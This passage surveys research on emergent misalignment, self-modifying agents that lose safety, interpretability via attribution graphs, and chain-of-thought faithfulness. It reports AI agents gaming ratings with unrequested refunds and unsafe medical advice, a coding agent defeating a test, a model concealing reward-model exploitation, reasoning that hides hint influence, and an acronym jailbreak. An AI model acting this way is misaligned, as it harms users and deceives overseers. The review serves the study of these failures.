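Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to predict how harmless a model's answer to each question would be after fine-tuning. They used two Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion weights, fine-tuned on insecure code or risky financial advice, and sets of 320 and 1,414 test questions. Before the fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal activity on each question and measured how strongly it pointed along each of 150 random directions. They then fitted a formula to predict the harmlessness scores after fine-tuning from these measurements, and tested it on questions left out of the fit.

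The formula explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in scores. For the larger set of questions, the typical error was about 20 points on a scale of 100, compared with 26.5 points from guessing the average every time. So the model's earlier activity contains information about where misalignment will appear. But Zhang and colleagues needed scores from the fine-tuned model to fit the formula, so they predicted its answers to new questions, not the effect of new training data.

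Their work also shows how hard it is to recognise risky data. They fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Training on the most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most popular answers caused some.

Emergent misalignment is only partly predictable. Once someone knows that a dataset causes it, a model's activity before training on that dataset gives a rough idea of which questions the misalignment will affect most. Prediction is harder with an unfamiliar dataset, because nobody has yet established whether it has a side effect or what that effect might be.

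### Forecasts for unfamiliar data

*From Data to Behavior* (2026) tests a method that examines the data and the model before fine-tuning to predict the effects. For one dataset that gave a Qwen model a hidden preference for pandas, the method predicted the direction of the effect correctly but underestimated its size. The preference appeared in 63.4% of answers, compared with the predicted 23.2%. Two simpler methods, which searched the data for suspicious keywords or meanings, predicted no effect.

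Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, created a much larger test. They used automated search to find 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but cause one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. Such effects also occur in commercial models. For example, Ye and colleagues mention business-skills data that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. In 63% of trials on a sample of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers correctly identified a behaviour that the data caused. Guessing would give 50%, and a leading language model scored 86%.

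The language model did much better than the researchers on the same datasets, so the researchers missed clues in the data. The search favoured datasets whose effects were hard to guess, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often people would misjudge ordinary training data.

Language models are less successful at predicting a whole pattern of side effects. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained three models to show each of 24 traits and measured how the other traits changed. Counterintuitively, training for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and training a model to claim to be sentient often made it more power-seeking. Forecasts that Claude Opus 5.5 made without seeing any results had a rank correlation of at most about 0.35 with the measured changes.

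The best predictor was the same fine-tuning carried out on the other two models, with a correlation of 0.71. Instructing a model to show the trait, without training it, had a correlation of 0.58 and took far less computation. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so some of the remaining error may be due to chance. For now, a developer who wants to know what a dataset will do can learn more from a trial run on another model than from asking Claude to predict the result.

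## Experiments on systems that change themselves

A self-modifying system produces its own training examples, notes or code as it works, so developers cannot examine them all or try them out on another model in advance. Most experiments therefore compare a system before and after it changes. A small electronic circuit is the best-known early example of automatic changes producing something the designer could not explain.

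### Thompson's evolved circuit

Adrian Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a program to design a circuit by trial and error. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000 by holding its output at 5 volts for one tone and at zero for the other. The program worked on a chip made of components called cells, which software can rewire at any time. It controlled 100 of these cells through a string of 1,800 bits, which set what each cell did and which neighbours it exchanged signals with.

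The task looked hard because the circuit had no clock or timer. A cell reacts within about five nanoseconds, but one cycle of the tones lasts 0.1 or 1 millisecond. Thompson writes that many people thought the task would be impossible.

The program started with 50 random strings and repeated three steps:

1. It loaded each string onto the real chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order.
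2. It scored each circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones.
3. It kept the best string and bred 49 new ones, mostly from high scorers, often splicing two strings together and flipping 2.7 bits on average.

None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. After about 3,500 rounds the output looked right apart from rare spikes, which had disappeared by about round 4,100. The run took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on a different project.

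The finished circuit used only 32 of the 100 cells. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet freezing them made the circuit work worse. The circuit also began to fail outside the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved. When Thompson moved the best design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and the program needed 100 more rounds to restore perfect performance. The score depended only on the output, so the program could use any physical property of the chip that helped.

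Later tests explained much of this. The circuit measures the length of each pulse in the incoming signal, which is about 500 microseconds for the low tone and 50 for the high one. During a pulse the circuit shows no detectable activity. When the pulse ends, one part starts to oscillate in a way that depends on the pulse's length, and the rest turns this difference into a steady output within 0.2 microseconds. The unconnected cells sit beside the paths these signals take and slightly alter their timing.

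How a circuit with no activity keeps track of time remained unexplained. One guess is that electric charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere in the chip. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate components reproduced the behaviour. But the tests showed that every pulse resets the circuit to the same logical state, which makes a sudden failure after long normal use very unlikely. An engineer could therefore establish this much about the circuit's reliability without fully explaining how it works.

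*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) repeated the experiment on a modern chip and again evolved a circuit that could distinguish tones.

### How an agent updates itself

A separate program chose every change to Thompson's circuit, so the circuit did not change itself. In *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, Jiang (2026) requires a self-evolving agent to supply at least one part of its own learning process, by choosing its goals, judging its results or writing its updates.

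Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe such agents with a general update rule:

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

θ stands for the agent's current components, which are its weights, memory, tools and workflow. τ is the record of what happened during a task, including the agent's actions, and r is the feedback it received. The procedure f turns these into new components, θ′, which the agent uses for the next task. For example, a customer-service agent might give a refund (τ), receive a high rating (r) and store both in its memory (θ′).

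Designers choose f to improve performance on the agent's tasks, but nothing in f protects a property that the feedback r does not measure. If r only records whether a program runs correctly, an agent could gradually stop refusing harmful requests without affecting r. Shao and colleagues call such unintended, harmful changes "misevolution" and looked for them in each of the four components.

### Retraining on problems the model sets itself

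Shao and colleagues studied changes to weights mainly through Absolute Zero, a method in which one model alternates between inventing programming problems and solving them. Software checks the answers, so nobody has to supply problems or solutions. The researchers compared four Qwen2.5 models before and after this training. Accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems rose by roughly 10 to 24 percentage points. The share of safe answers on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, fell by 4.5 to 7.8 points. Refusals to write malicious code, tested in two of the models, fell much further, from 31.3% to 0.6% and from 32.5% to 5.0%.

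To see when the loss of safety occurred, they repeated the training for 200 steps on two of the models and ran HarmBench every ten steps. The share of safe answers fell gradually throughout, with no sudden collapse.

A further experiment makes it doubtful that self-modification was the cause. Shao and colleagues collected the programming problems that one model had solved correctly during self-training and used them for ordinary fine-tuning of the original model. Its share of safe answers fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after self-training. The examples contained no harmful content, unlike the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless problems can thus erode safety at least as much as letting the model direct its own training. This was one comparison on one model, so it doesn't show that self-training is generally safer.

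Weak initial safety training can't be the whole explanation for the decline, even though these models started with unsafe answers to about a third of the HarmBench requests. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) tested models that initially refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests. After 500 steps of self-training, they refused only about 70% to 75%, and most of the drop came in the first 200 steps. The pattern was similar in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and under two training methods.

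### Memories that change behaviour

An agent can start refusing fewer harmful requests even if its weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, a coding agent built on the 480-billion-weight Qwen3-Coder. They had it work through 50 real software problems three times and write down strategies that had helped. With these notes in its prompt, it solved 60% of the problems instead of 46%, but it refused only 54.4% of 160 requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%. The share of requests that led to a successful attack rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, because many of the new answers were incomplete or faulty.

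The notes were about fixing software, so it is not obvious why they would make a model more willing to write malware. The prompt also became longer and told the model to use the strategies provided to complete the task, and either change could have had some effect on its own. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examined cases in which stored experience turned a safe response into an unsafe one. It attributes these cases to the memories being mostly accounts of carrying out tasks. Instructions for lighting a fire may be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

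An agent can also learn from its memory to pursue good ratings at the expense of the people it serves. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent saw three successful and three failed past interactions before answering a new request. In one service case, a customer asked only about the exchange policy, but the records showed that refunds earned high ratings, and the agent gave a refund. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a person who had been shot, because similar advice had earned good feedback before.

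Without the memories, none of the seven models gave an unsafe answer. With them, GPT-5 gave one in 14 of the 40 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39, according to one round of automated judging. Human judges disagreed with the automated judge on at most two cases per model. Because the researchers wrote the records, these cases show that models can learn bad habits from biased records, but not how often real agents would collect such records.

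They tested this second point in a simulation where a customer-service agent started with an empty memory and dealt with 100 simulated customers. Its answers to ten test questions stayed about as safe as at the start until round 60, when safety collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Unlike the slow decline during retraining, this collapse was sudden and had a plausible cause that could be read in the logs. To confirm the cause, the researchers would have to delete the memory of that interaction and rerun the simulation to see whether safety still collapsed.

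The effect of memory was less clear in another experiment, where researchers gave agents 30 tasks for which the necessary tools were broken and counted how often the agents made up a result. Adding a store of about 1,300 earlier plans raised the count from 19 to 22 for one model and from 18 to 21 for another. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

### Tools and workflows

Agents that write their own tools may reuse them in situations where they are unsafe. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks, each consisting of a harmless task followed by a similar but risky one. For example, the first task might be to unpack an ordinary archive of files, and the second to unpack an archive containing a file path designed to overwrite an important file.

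Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. The study's summary gives a figure of more than 76%, but only GPT-4o reached 76%. The tool was flawed in 34.5% of the tasks, and in another 31% the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. The study did not report how often the same models would make these mistakes if they wrote new code for the second task. Without that comparison, the failures may be due more to how the models program than to the effect of keeping tools.

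Agents were also poor at rejecting dangerous tools made by others. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 test cases, and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused in 7.28% of cases. The test mainly measures resistance to attack, but it matters for self-modifying systems because an agent that adopts a tool adds someone else's code to itself.

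Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to organise an agent's steps. AFlow started with a workflow that requested a single answer. After 20 rounds, it had arrived at one that generated three answers and chose between them. Accuracy on a set of programming problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. But the agent's refusal rate for requests to write malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although nothing in the new workflow looked dangerous.

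The selection step explains at least part of this. It tended to pick the more detailed answer, and an answer that complies with a request usually has more detail than a refusal. If each of the three answers independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals 4.8% of the time (0.363³), which is close to the measured 5.6%. The agreement may be partly luck, since one model's answers to the same request are unlikely to be independent. Still, an engineer who read the workflow and thought about refusals could have predicted the direction of the change.

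The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own program while the weights of its underlying language model stay fixed. In each round it takes an earlier version of itself from an archive, edits that version's code and tests the result on programming problems. Over 80 rounds, its success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. In one experiment it improved its score by defeating a test instead of solving the problem the test checked for.

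*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, another system that modifies its own implementation. It adds that someone has to test the updated agent to establish whether the changes help, because an agent can store and reuse changes that don't.

### Remedies and newer models

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for each kind of change. For weights, they gave one Absolute Zero model further training on 1,000 pairs of safe and less safe answers. For memory, they told the agent to treat its notes as references and decide independently. For workflows, they asked the selection step to avoid unsafe answers. The table shows the share of safe answers in the first row and of refusals in the other two:

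| What changed | Before | After the change | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute Zero) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The memory remedy did not reduce the agent's success on software problems. A request to check outside projects for danger had a larger effect, raising one model's refusal rate for malicious tools from 7.28% to 69.0%. None of the three remedies in the table fully restored the original behaviour. The workflow remedy also required someone to find the faulty step first, and before the search nobody knew which steps the final workflow would contain.

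Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory, later repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 newer models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. Biased memories raised GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe answers from 0% to 100% in customer service and from 40% to 100% in sales, but the rate stayed at 0% in finance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any of the four fields, with or without the memories, so the ability to learn from past feedback does not necessarily make an agent unsafe.

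GPT-5.2 gave unsafe answers in 25 of the 40 cases, compared with GPT-5's 14 in the earlier study, but this doesn't establish that the newer model is more easily misled, because the test or its judging seems to have changed. No model failed without memories in the earlier study, whereas ten of the 11 models in the later one failed at least 40% of the sales cases without them.

Resistance to one kind of change did not guarantee resistance to another. When agents reused tools they had made, 24% to 56% of the risky tasks ended unsafely, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 40%. Liu and colleagues report that the rate was zero before the agents could change themselves, but they counted a failure only when an agent reused a stored tool, so an agent without stored tools could not be counted as failing.

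The follow-up also includes a more reassuring result. Liu and colleagues monitored agents running on the program OpenClaw as they interacted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents could change their own core settings in response to what they read there. Liu and colleagues conclude that such changes may not make the agents less safe.

### An agent that sees the screen and retrains itself

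Most of these systems handle only text. The closest test of the claim about combined modalities and self-modification involves SEAgent, which works from images of a computer screen and retrains its own weights. Despite the similar name, it is unrelated to the coding agent SE-Agent. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAgent*, built it to learn unfamiliar software without human examples. They started with UI-TARS, a model with 7 billion weights that reads screenshots and operates the mouse and keyboard, and put it through a repeating cycle:

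1. A second model, which also reads images, describes the buttons and text on the screen.
2. A language model uses these descriptions to write a guidebook to the software and to set tasks.
3. UI-TARS attempts the tasks.
4. The second model reviews the whole attempt and labels each action as useful or as a cause of failure.
5. Reinforcement learning changes UI-TARS's weights to make the useful actions more likely and the failures less likely.
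6. The language model updates the guidebook and sets harder tasks.

To reinforce a useful action, the training procedure asks UI-TARS for several new attempts at the same step. An attempt earns one point for the right type of action, such as a click, and up to one more for how closely it matches the action labelled as useful. The procedure then compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

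If four attempts earn 2, 1.5, 1.5 and 0 points, the average is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.75. The best attempt has an advantage of 1 and the worst has −1.67, so training makes the best more likely and the worst less likely. This reward does not encourage the agent to turn down a harmful request or avoid a suspicious website.

Sun and colleagues trained a separate specialist for each of five programs, including a photo editor, a video player and a word processor. They then fine-tuned a single model on the specialists' successful attempts and repeated the cycle with that model. Its average success rate was 34.5%, up from 11.3% for the original UI-TARS, and the rate rose in all five programs.

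Shao and colleagues later tested the original and retrained models for safety on 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a set of risky computer tasks. The share of cases in which the agent completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. (If each category of task counts equally, the second figure is 53.3%.) The change differed greatly between categories:

| Category | Original model | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
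| Fake websites that try to steal information | 18.2% | 71.4% |
| Multimedia | 60.0% | 91.7% |
| Operating system | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Fraudulent emails | 55.6% | 72.7% |
| Web | 54.5% | 68.2% |
| Code | 68.2% | 77.3% |
| Office software | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Accounts | 8.3% | 14.3% |
| Social media | 0% | 0% |
| Tests meant to keep out automated users | 44.4% | 12.5% |

Each category has only about 14 cases on average, so the results for individual categories are unreliable, but the overall rise is larger than expected from chance alone. In one multimedia case, a user wanted to put a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten people on social media. The original model refused, while the retrained one opened the editing software and inserted the picture. The retrained model also clicked on fake websites that the original avoided.

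Part of the rise might reflect greater skill, since an agent that has become three times as successful at using software will also complete more of the harmful tasks it attempts. Skill is unlikely to explain all of the rise, because clicking on a fake website requires little skill and the retrained model also agreed to requests that the original had refused. Shao and colleagues also measured how often the agent intended to do something unsafe, whether or not it succeeded, and this rate rose in most categories too.

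### Whether combining the two made a difference

The SEAgent results show that a system with both features became less safe, but not that the combination was responsible. Testing that requires four versions of the agent, as set out in the comparison of combined modalities and self-modification at the start. Let V be the share of unsafe outcomes for an agent that sees the screen and does not retrain itself, and V′ the share after it has retrained itself. Let T and T′ be the corresponding shares for an agent that reads only text. The extra effect of having both features is

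(V′ − V) − (T′ − T)

SEAgent, which uses vision, became 15.8 percentage points less safe after retraining. No one has measured the same change in a text-only version. If that version also became 15.8 points less safe, vision would have added nothing to the harm from retraining. If it became 5 points less safe, the combination of vision and retraining would account for the other 10.8.

The results for Absolute Zero can't fill this gap, because it used different models, training and tests. A better control would give UI-TARS a written description of each screen in place of the screenshot, and retrain it on the same tasks. Many agents already work from text instead of screenshots. Jiang classes an agent that reads only a web page's underlying code as text-only, even if the page contains pictures. The control would be harder to build for a photo editor, where the agent has to see the picture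 to do the task well.

Vision could matter. Models that can draw a face accurately may be unable to describe it, so a model that has learned to refuse a written request may not apply the same caution to something it sees on a screen. But SEAgent also lost its ability to refuse some written instructions, and text-only models lose that ability when they retrain themselves.

Ordinary fine-tuning is another possible cause. SEAgent's training includes a stage of fine-tuning on successful attempts, and in the Absolute Zero experiment that kind of training did more damage than self-directed learning. To separate the two possible causes, researchers could train UI-TARS on an equal number of harmless tasks chosen by people and then run the same safety test.

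Shao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, so someone who knew that work could have predicted that SEAgent would become less safe. It would have been much harder to predict that the agent would become far more likely to fall for fake websites but less likely to get past tests meant to exclude automated users.

More recent work has not settled the question. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) found that agents that save their successes as reusable skills can also save and reuse unsafe successes. These agents did computer tasks, but because such agents can read a screen as either text or an image, isolating the effect of vision would still require comparing the two. In November 2026, Jiang surveyed self-modifying agents that solve visual problems, generate images, operate software and control robots, and found that researchers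 had not made the measurements needed to show that the agents' improvements come from self-modification. Showing this would require comparing each agent with a version that had the same training budget but could not direct its own learning.

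## Looking inside networks to explain their behaviour

In safety tests, SEAgent clicked on more fake websites after it retrained itself, but the tests did not show what had changed inside the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by examining its internal computation. They have worked out in detail how a few tiny networks operate, including one that adds numbers by treating them as angles. They can partly explain some of the answers that commercial models give.

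### Why single units are hard to read

Studying what each neuron responds to often fails to explain a network's behaviour because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things, as Anthropic researchers explain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across several neurons.

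Even two units can store three concepts. Suppose that each concept produces its own pair of activity levels:

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Tax | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Violin | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To measure a concept's strength, a later layer can multiply the current activity levels by that concept's pair and add the two results. If the text is about a cat, the readings are 1 for cat and −0.5 for each of the others, so ignoring negative readings leaves only cat. If both cat and tax are present, their activities add up to 0.5 and 0.87. The readings are then 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which still identify the right two concepts, but more weakly. If all three are present, the activities cancel out and the information is lost.

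The scheme works well when few concepts occur together, as in most text. But someone who examined only unit 2 would see it respond to both taxes and violins, and would struggle to say what it is for.

Individual weights can also be hard to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that one weight can contribute differently to each of many circuits, which are groups of connected components that together produce a behaviour.

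### From features to an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) dealt with superposition by training a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the neurons of the first. The transcoder uses many more units, called features. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has up to 30 million features.

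Each feature multiplies the model's internal values at a token by its own set of weights and adds up the results. If the total is below a threshold, the feature stays off. If it is above, the feature adds a fixed pattern, scaled by its activity, to the predicted output of the neurons in its own layer and all later ones. Training minimises

squared prediction error + λ × penalty for active features

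where λ is a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty keeps most features off, so that only about a hundred are active at each token. Many of those turn out to match a concept that a person can name after reading the passages on which the feature is active.

The imitation is far from exact. When the researchers replaced the neurons of a small 18-layer model with features, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test was demanding because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

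To explain a single output, they take these steps:

1. They run the original model on the prompt. They record its attention patterns and the difference between the real output of its neurons and the output the features predict.
2. They build a replacement for this prompt only, with the attention patterns fixed and the differences added back as "error nodes". It gives exactly the same output as the original.
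3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activity by the strength of the connection. A feature with activity 4 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 2. If another has activity 3 and a connection of −0.2, it subtracts 0.6, and the later feature receives 1.4 in total.
4. They remove the features and connections that matter least to the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the share of the behaviour explained by 20%.
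5. They group features with similar roles by hand and give each group a label.
6. They suppress or strengthen these groups in the original model and check whether its behaviour changes as expected.

The diagram that remains after step 4 is called an attribution graph. It often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers group them.

The tests in step 6 are essential because two networks can produce the same output in different ways. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and its graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses both the two-step route and a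 shortcut.

The method fixes the attention patterns, so a graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved. In July 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues) extended the graphs to cover attention patterns.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The best-known attribution graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59. Several paths of features work in parallel, one of which finds the last digit. In that path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates features for sums ending in 5. In effect, the model has memorised this entry of the one-digit addition table. Other paths estimate the size of the answer by combining features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 to produce features for a sum near 92.

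Together these give 95. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate off by less than five is enough to pick out the right one.

The researchers then interfered with each path. When they suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. Its estimate of the answer's size was mostly unaffected. But when they suppressed the features for a second number ending in 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6. The two paths are largely separate, although this account does not predict every result.

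The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in very different texts. In one, the model has to predict the publication year of an article in volume 36 of a journal. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. An explanation found in a simple sum therefore correctly predicted the effect of a change in a different setting.

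When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described the method taught at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. But the graph for this conversation contained the same parallel paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, and that its method of addition developed separately during training. The inaccurate explanation therefore need not have been an attempt to deceive.

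A later Anthropic study, from July 2026, may help explain the mismatch. It found that Claude can report on and reason with a small set of internal representations, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing, according to a summary relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. If the addition paths are part of the automatic processing, the model would be unable to describe them.

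### How often the method succeeds

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successful ones, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, features for a possible last word, such as "rabbit", were sometimes active before the second line began. Inserting a different planned word changed the ending as intended in 70% of a sample of 25 poems. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. For the rest, it is hard to tell whether the model did not plan ahead or the transcoder had no features for the planned words.

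A graph can also explain what a model did without explaining why it failed to do something else. In one case, a user hid the word "bomb" in the initials of a phrase and asked for instructions, and the model began to answer before refusing in its next sentence. The graph showed that the model had produced the word piece by piece, without first combining the letters into a concept that could trigger a refusal. It also suggested that refusals were more likely at the start of a sentence. The researchers tested this by telling the model not to use punctuation, which made the trick somewhat more effective. But the graph did not show why the refusal features stayed mostly inactive after the model had written the whole word.

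The method has also helped researchers study hidden goals. Anthropic researchers had trained a model to exploit known faults in the scoring system used in its training, and to keep quiet about it. For example, the model often added an unrequested verse to its poems because it had been trained on text saying that the scoring system favoured such verses. Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature related to these faults was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one when they presented the same messages without the conversation format. Suppressing the related features cut the probability that the model would begin an extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

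These researchers already knew the model's goal, which made it much easier to find. Lindsey and colleagues warn that if their method found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

### Features shared between languages and images

If a model uses the same features for different kinds of input, one explanation can cover them all. There is good evidence that models share features across languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, although only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three reduced graphs. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt each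 time.

The evidence for pictures is more preliminary. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports visual features that work across different formats, including SVG (code that describes shapes) and ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters). Anthropic asks readers to treat such updates like early experiments shared at a lab meeting. Both formats are made of text, so the findings do not establish that a photograph of a cat and the word "cat" activate the same features. To test that, researchers would have to find features active on both and check that altering them changes the model's response to each.

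Shared features would not guarantee that an ability carries over from one task to another. The models that could draw a face but not describe it may have represented the face in a form that only the drawing process could use.

Researchers have started to apply these methods to robots. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines how robot models use written instructions. It notes that testing components by direct intervention scales poorly. Splitting a network into features gives a more detailed picture, but creates so many nodes that testing them all directly is impractical.

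### What written reasoning reveals

Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and reading it takes much less work than building an attribution graph. But the reasoning is a good guide only if it reflects what produced the answer, a property called faithfulness. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a path from the prompt, through the reasoning, to the answer. If the prompt affects the answer by another route, someone who reads the reasoning will miss that influence.

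Lindsey and colleagues traced one such failure in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model a problem that required it to multiply cos(23423) by 5, and told it that a person had got 4 as the answer. The model cannot calculate this cosine directly. The graph showed that it divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. The true value is about 0.755, with the angle in radians. When the researchers suggested a different final answer, the model's reasoning consistently arrived at that one. On an easier problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that the model did calculate the root, and a wrong suggestion did not change the result.

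Other researchers test faithfulness on a larger scale by adding hints. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In a further experiment, reinforcement learning made a model use hints more often to earn rewards, but the model mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

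Young repeated the hint test on 12 open models, using 498 questions from MMLU and a set of difficult science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each hint, all of which pointed to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer. Another language model then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint. In the 10,276 cases where a written hint was influential, it did so 69.7% of the time:

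| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

Individual models acknowledged between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the hints, and their rates had little to do with model size. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the earlier study. Young's more explicit hints could explain the increase, as could a change in the model version or a more lenient judge.

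The method of judging affects the results. When Young used keyword searches backed up by three other language models, the overall rate rose to 82.6%, and one model's rate rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. Some unacknowledged cases may also be miscounted, because a model can switch to the suggested answer by chance. These tests therefore show that written reasoning often leaves out an important influence, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

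The final answers were even less informative than the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the information, though a model that has learned to answer briefly would leave out most of its reasoning anyway.

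Hint tests show whether the reasoning mentions one known influence. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of the reasoning mattered. They stopped a model before and after a step, generated 50 continuations from each point, and counted how many reached the answer that the model had originally given:

importance = share reaching that answer after the step − share reaching it before

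In one geometry problem, the model twice paused to look for a mistake, in similar words. One check made no difference, but the other found an error in the position of a point and raised the share from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the reasoning were better than a simple baseline at picking out the important steps, but fell well short of the accuracy that the measurements allowed. A model trained for this task came close to that limit when the final answer was wrong, but not when it was right.

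A step can score zero and still be necessary. If all 50 continuations would carry out the same essential calculation anyway, writing it down does not change the share that reach the correct answer. In 61% of its responses with the longer reasoning mode switched on, the smallest model was likely to reach the correct answer from every point, compared with 24% without it. The researchers conclude that more of the problems were effectively solved before the response began, but the continuations included all the remaining reasoning, which the model may still have needed to find the answer.

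### Networks trained to be easier to read

Attribution graphs describe a replacement network, whose features may partly reflect its builders' choices. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried instead to make the network itself readable. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

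The OpenAI researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it after they froze every other component at its average activity, which removes the information that component carries. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

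The circuit for closing a quotation has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value from there, which the model uses to choose the closing mark.

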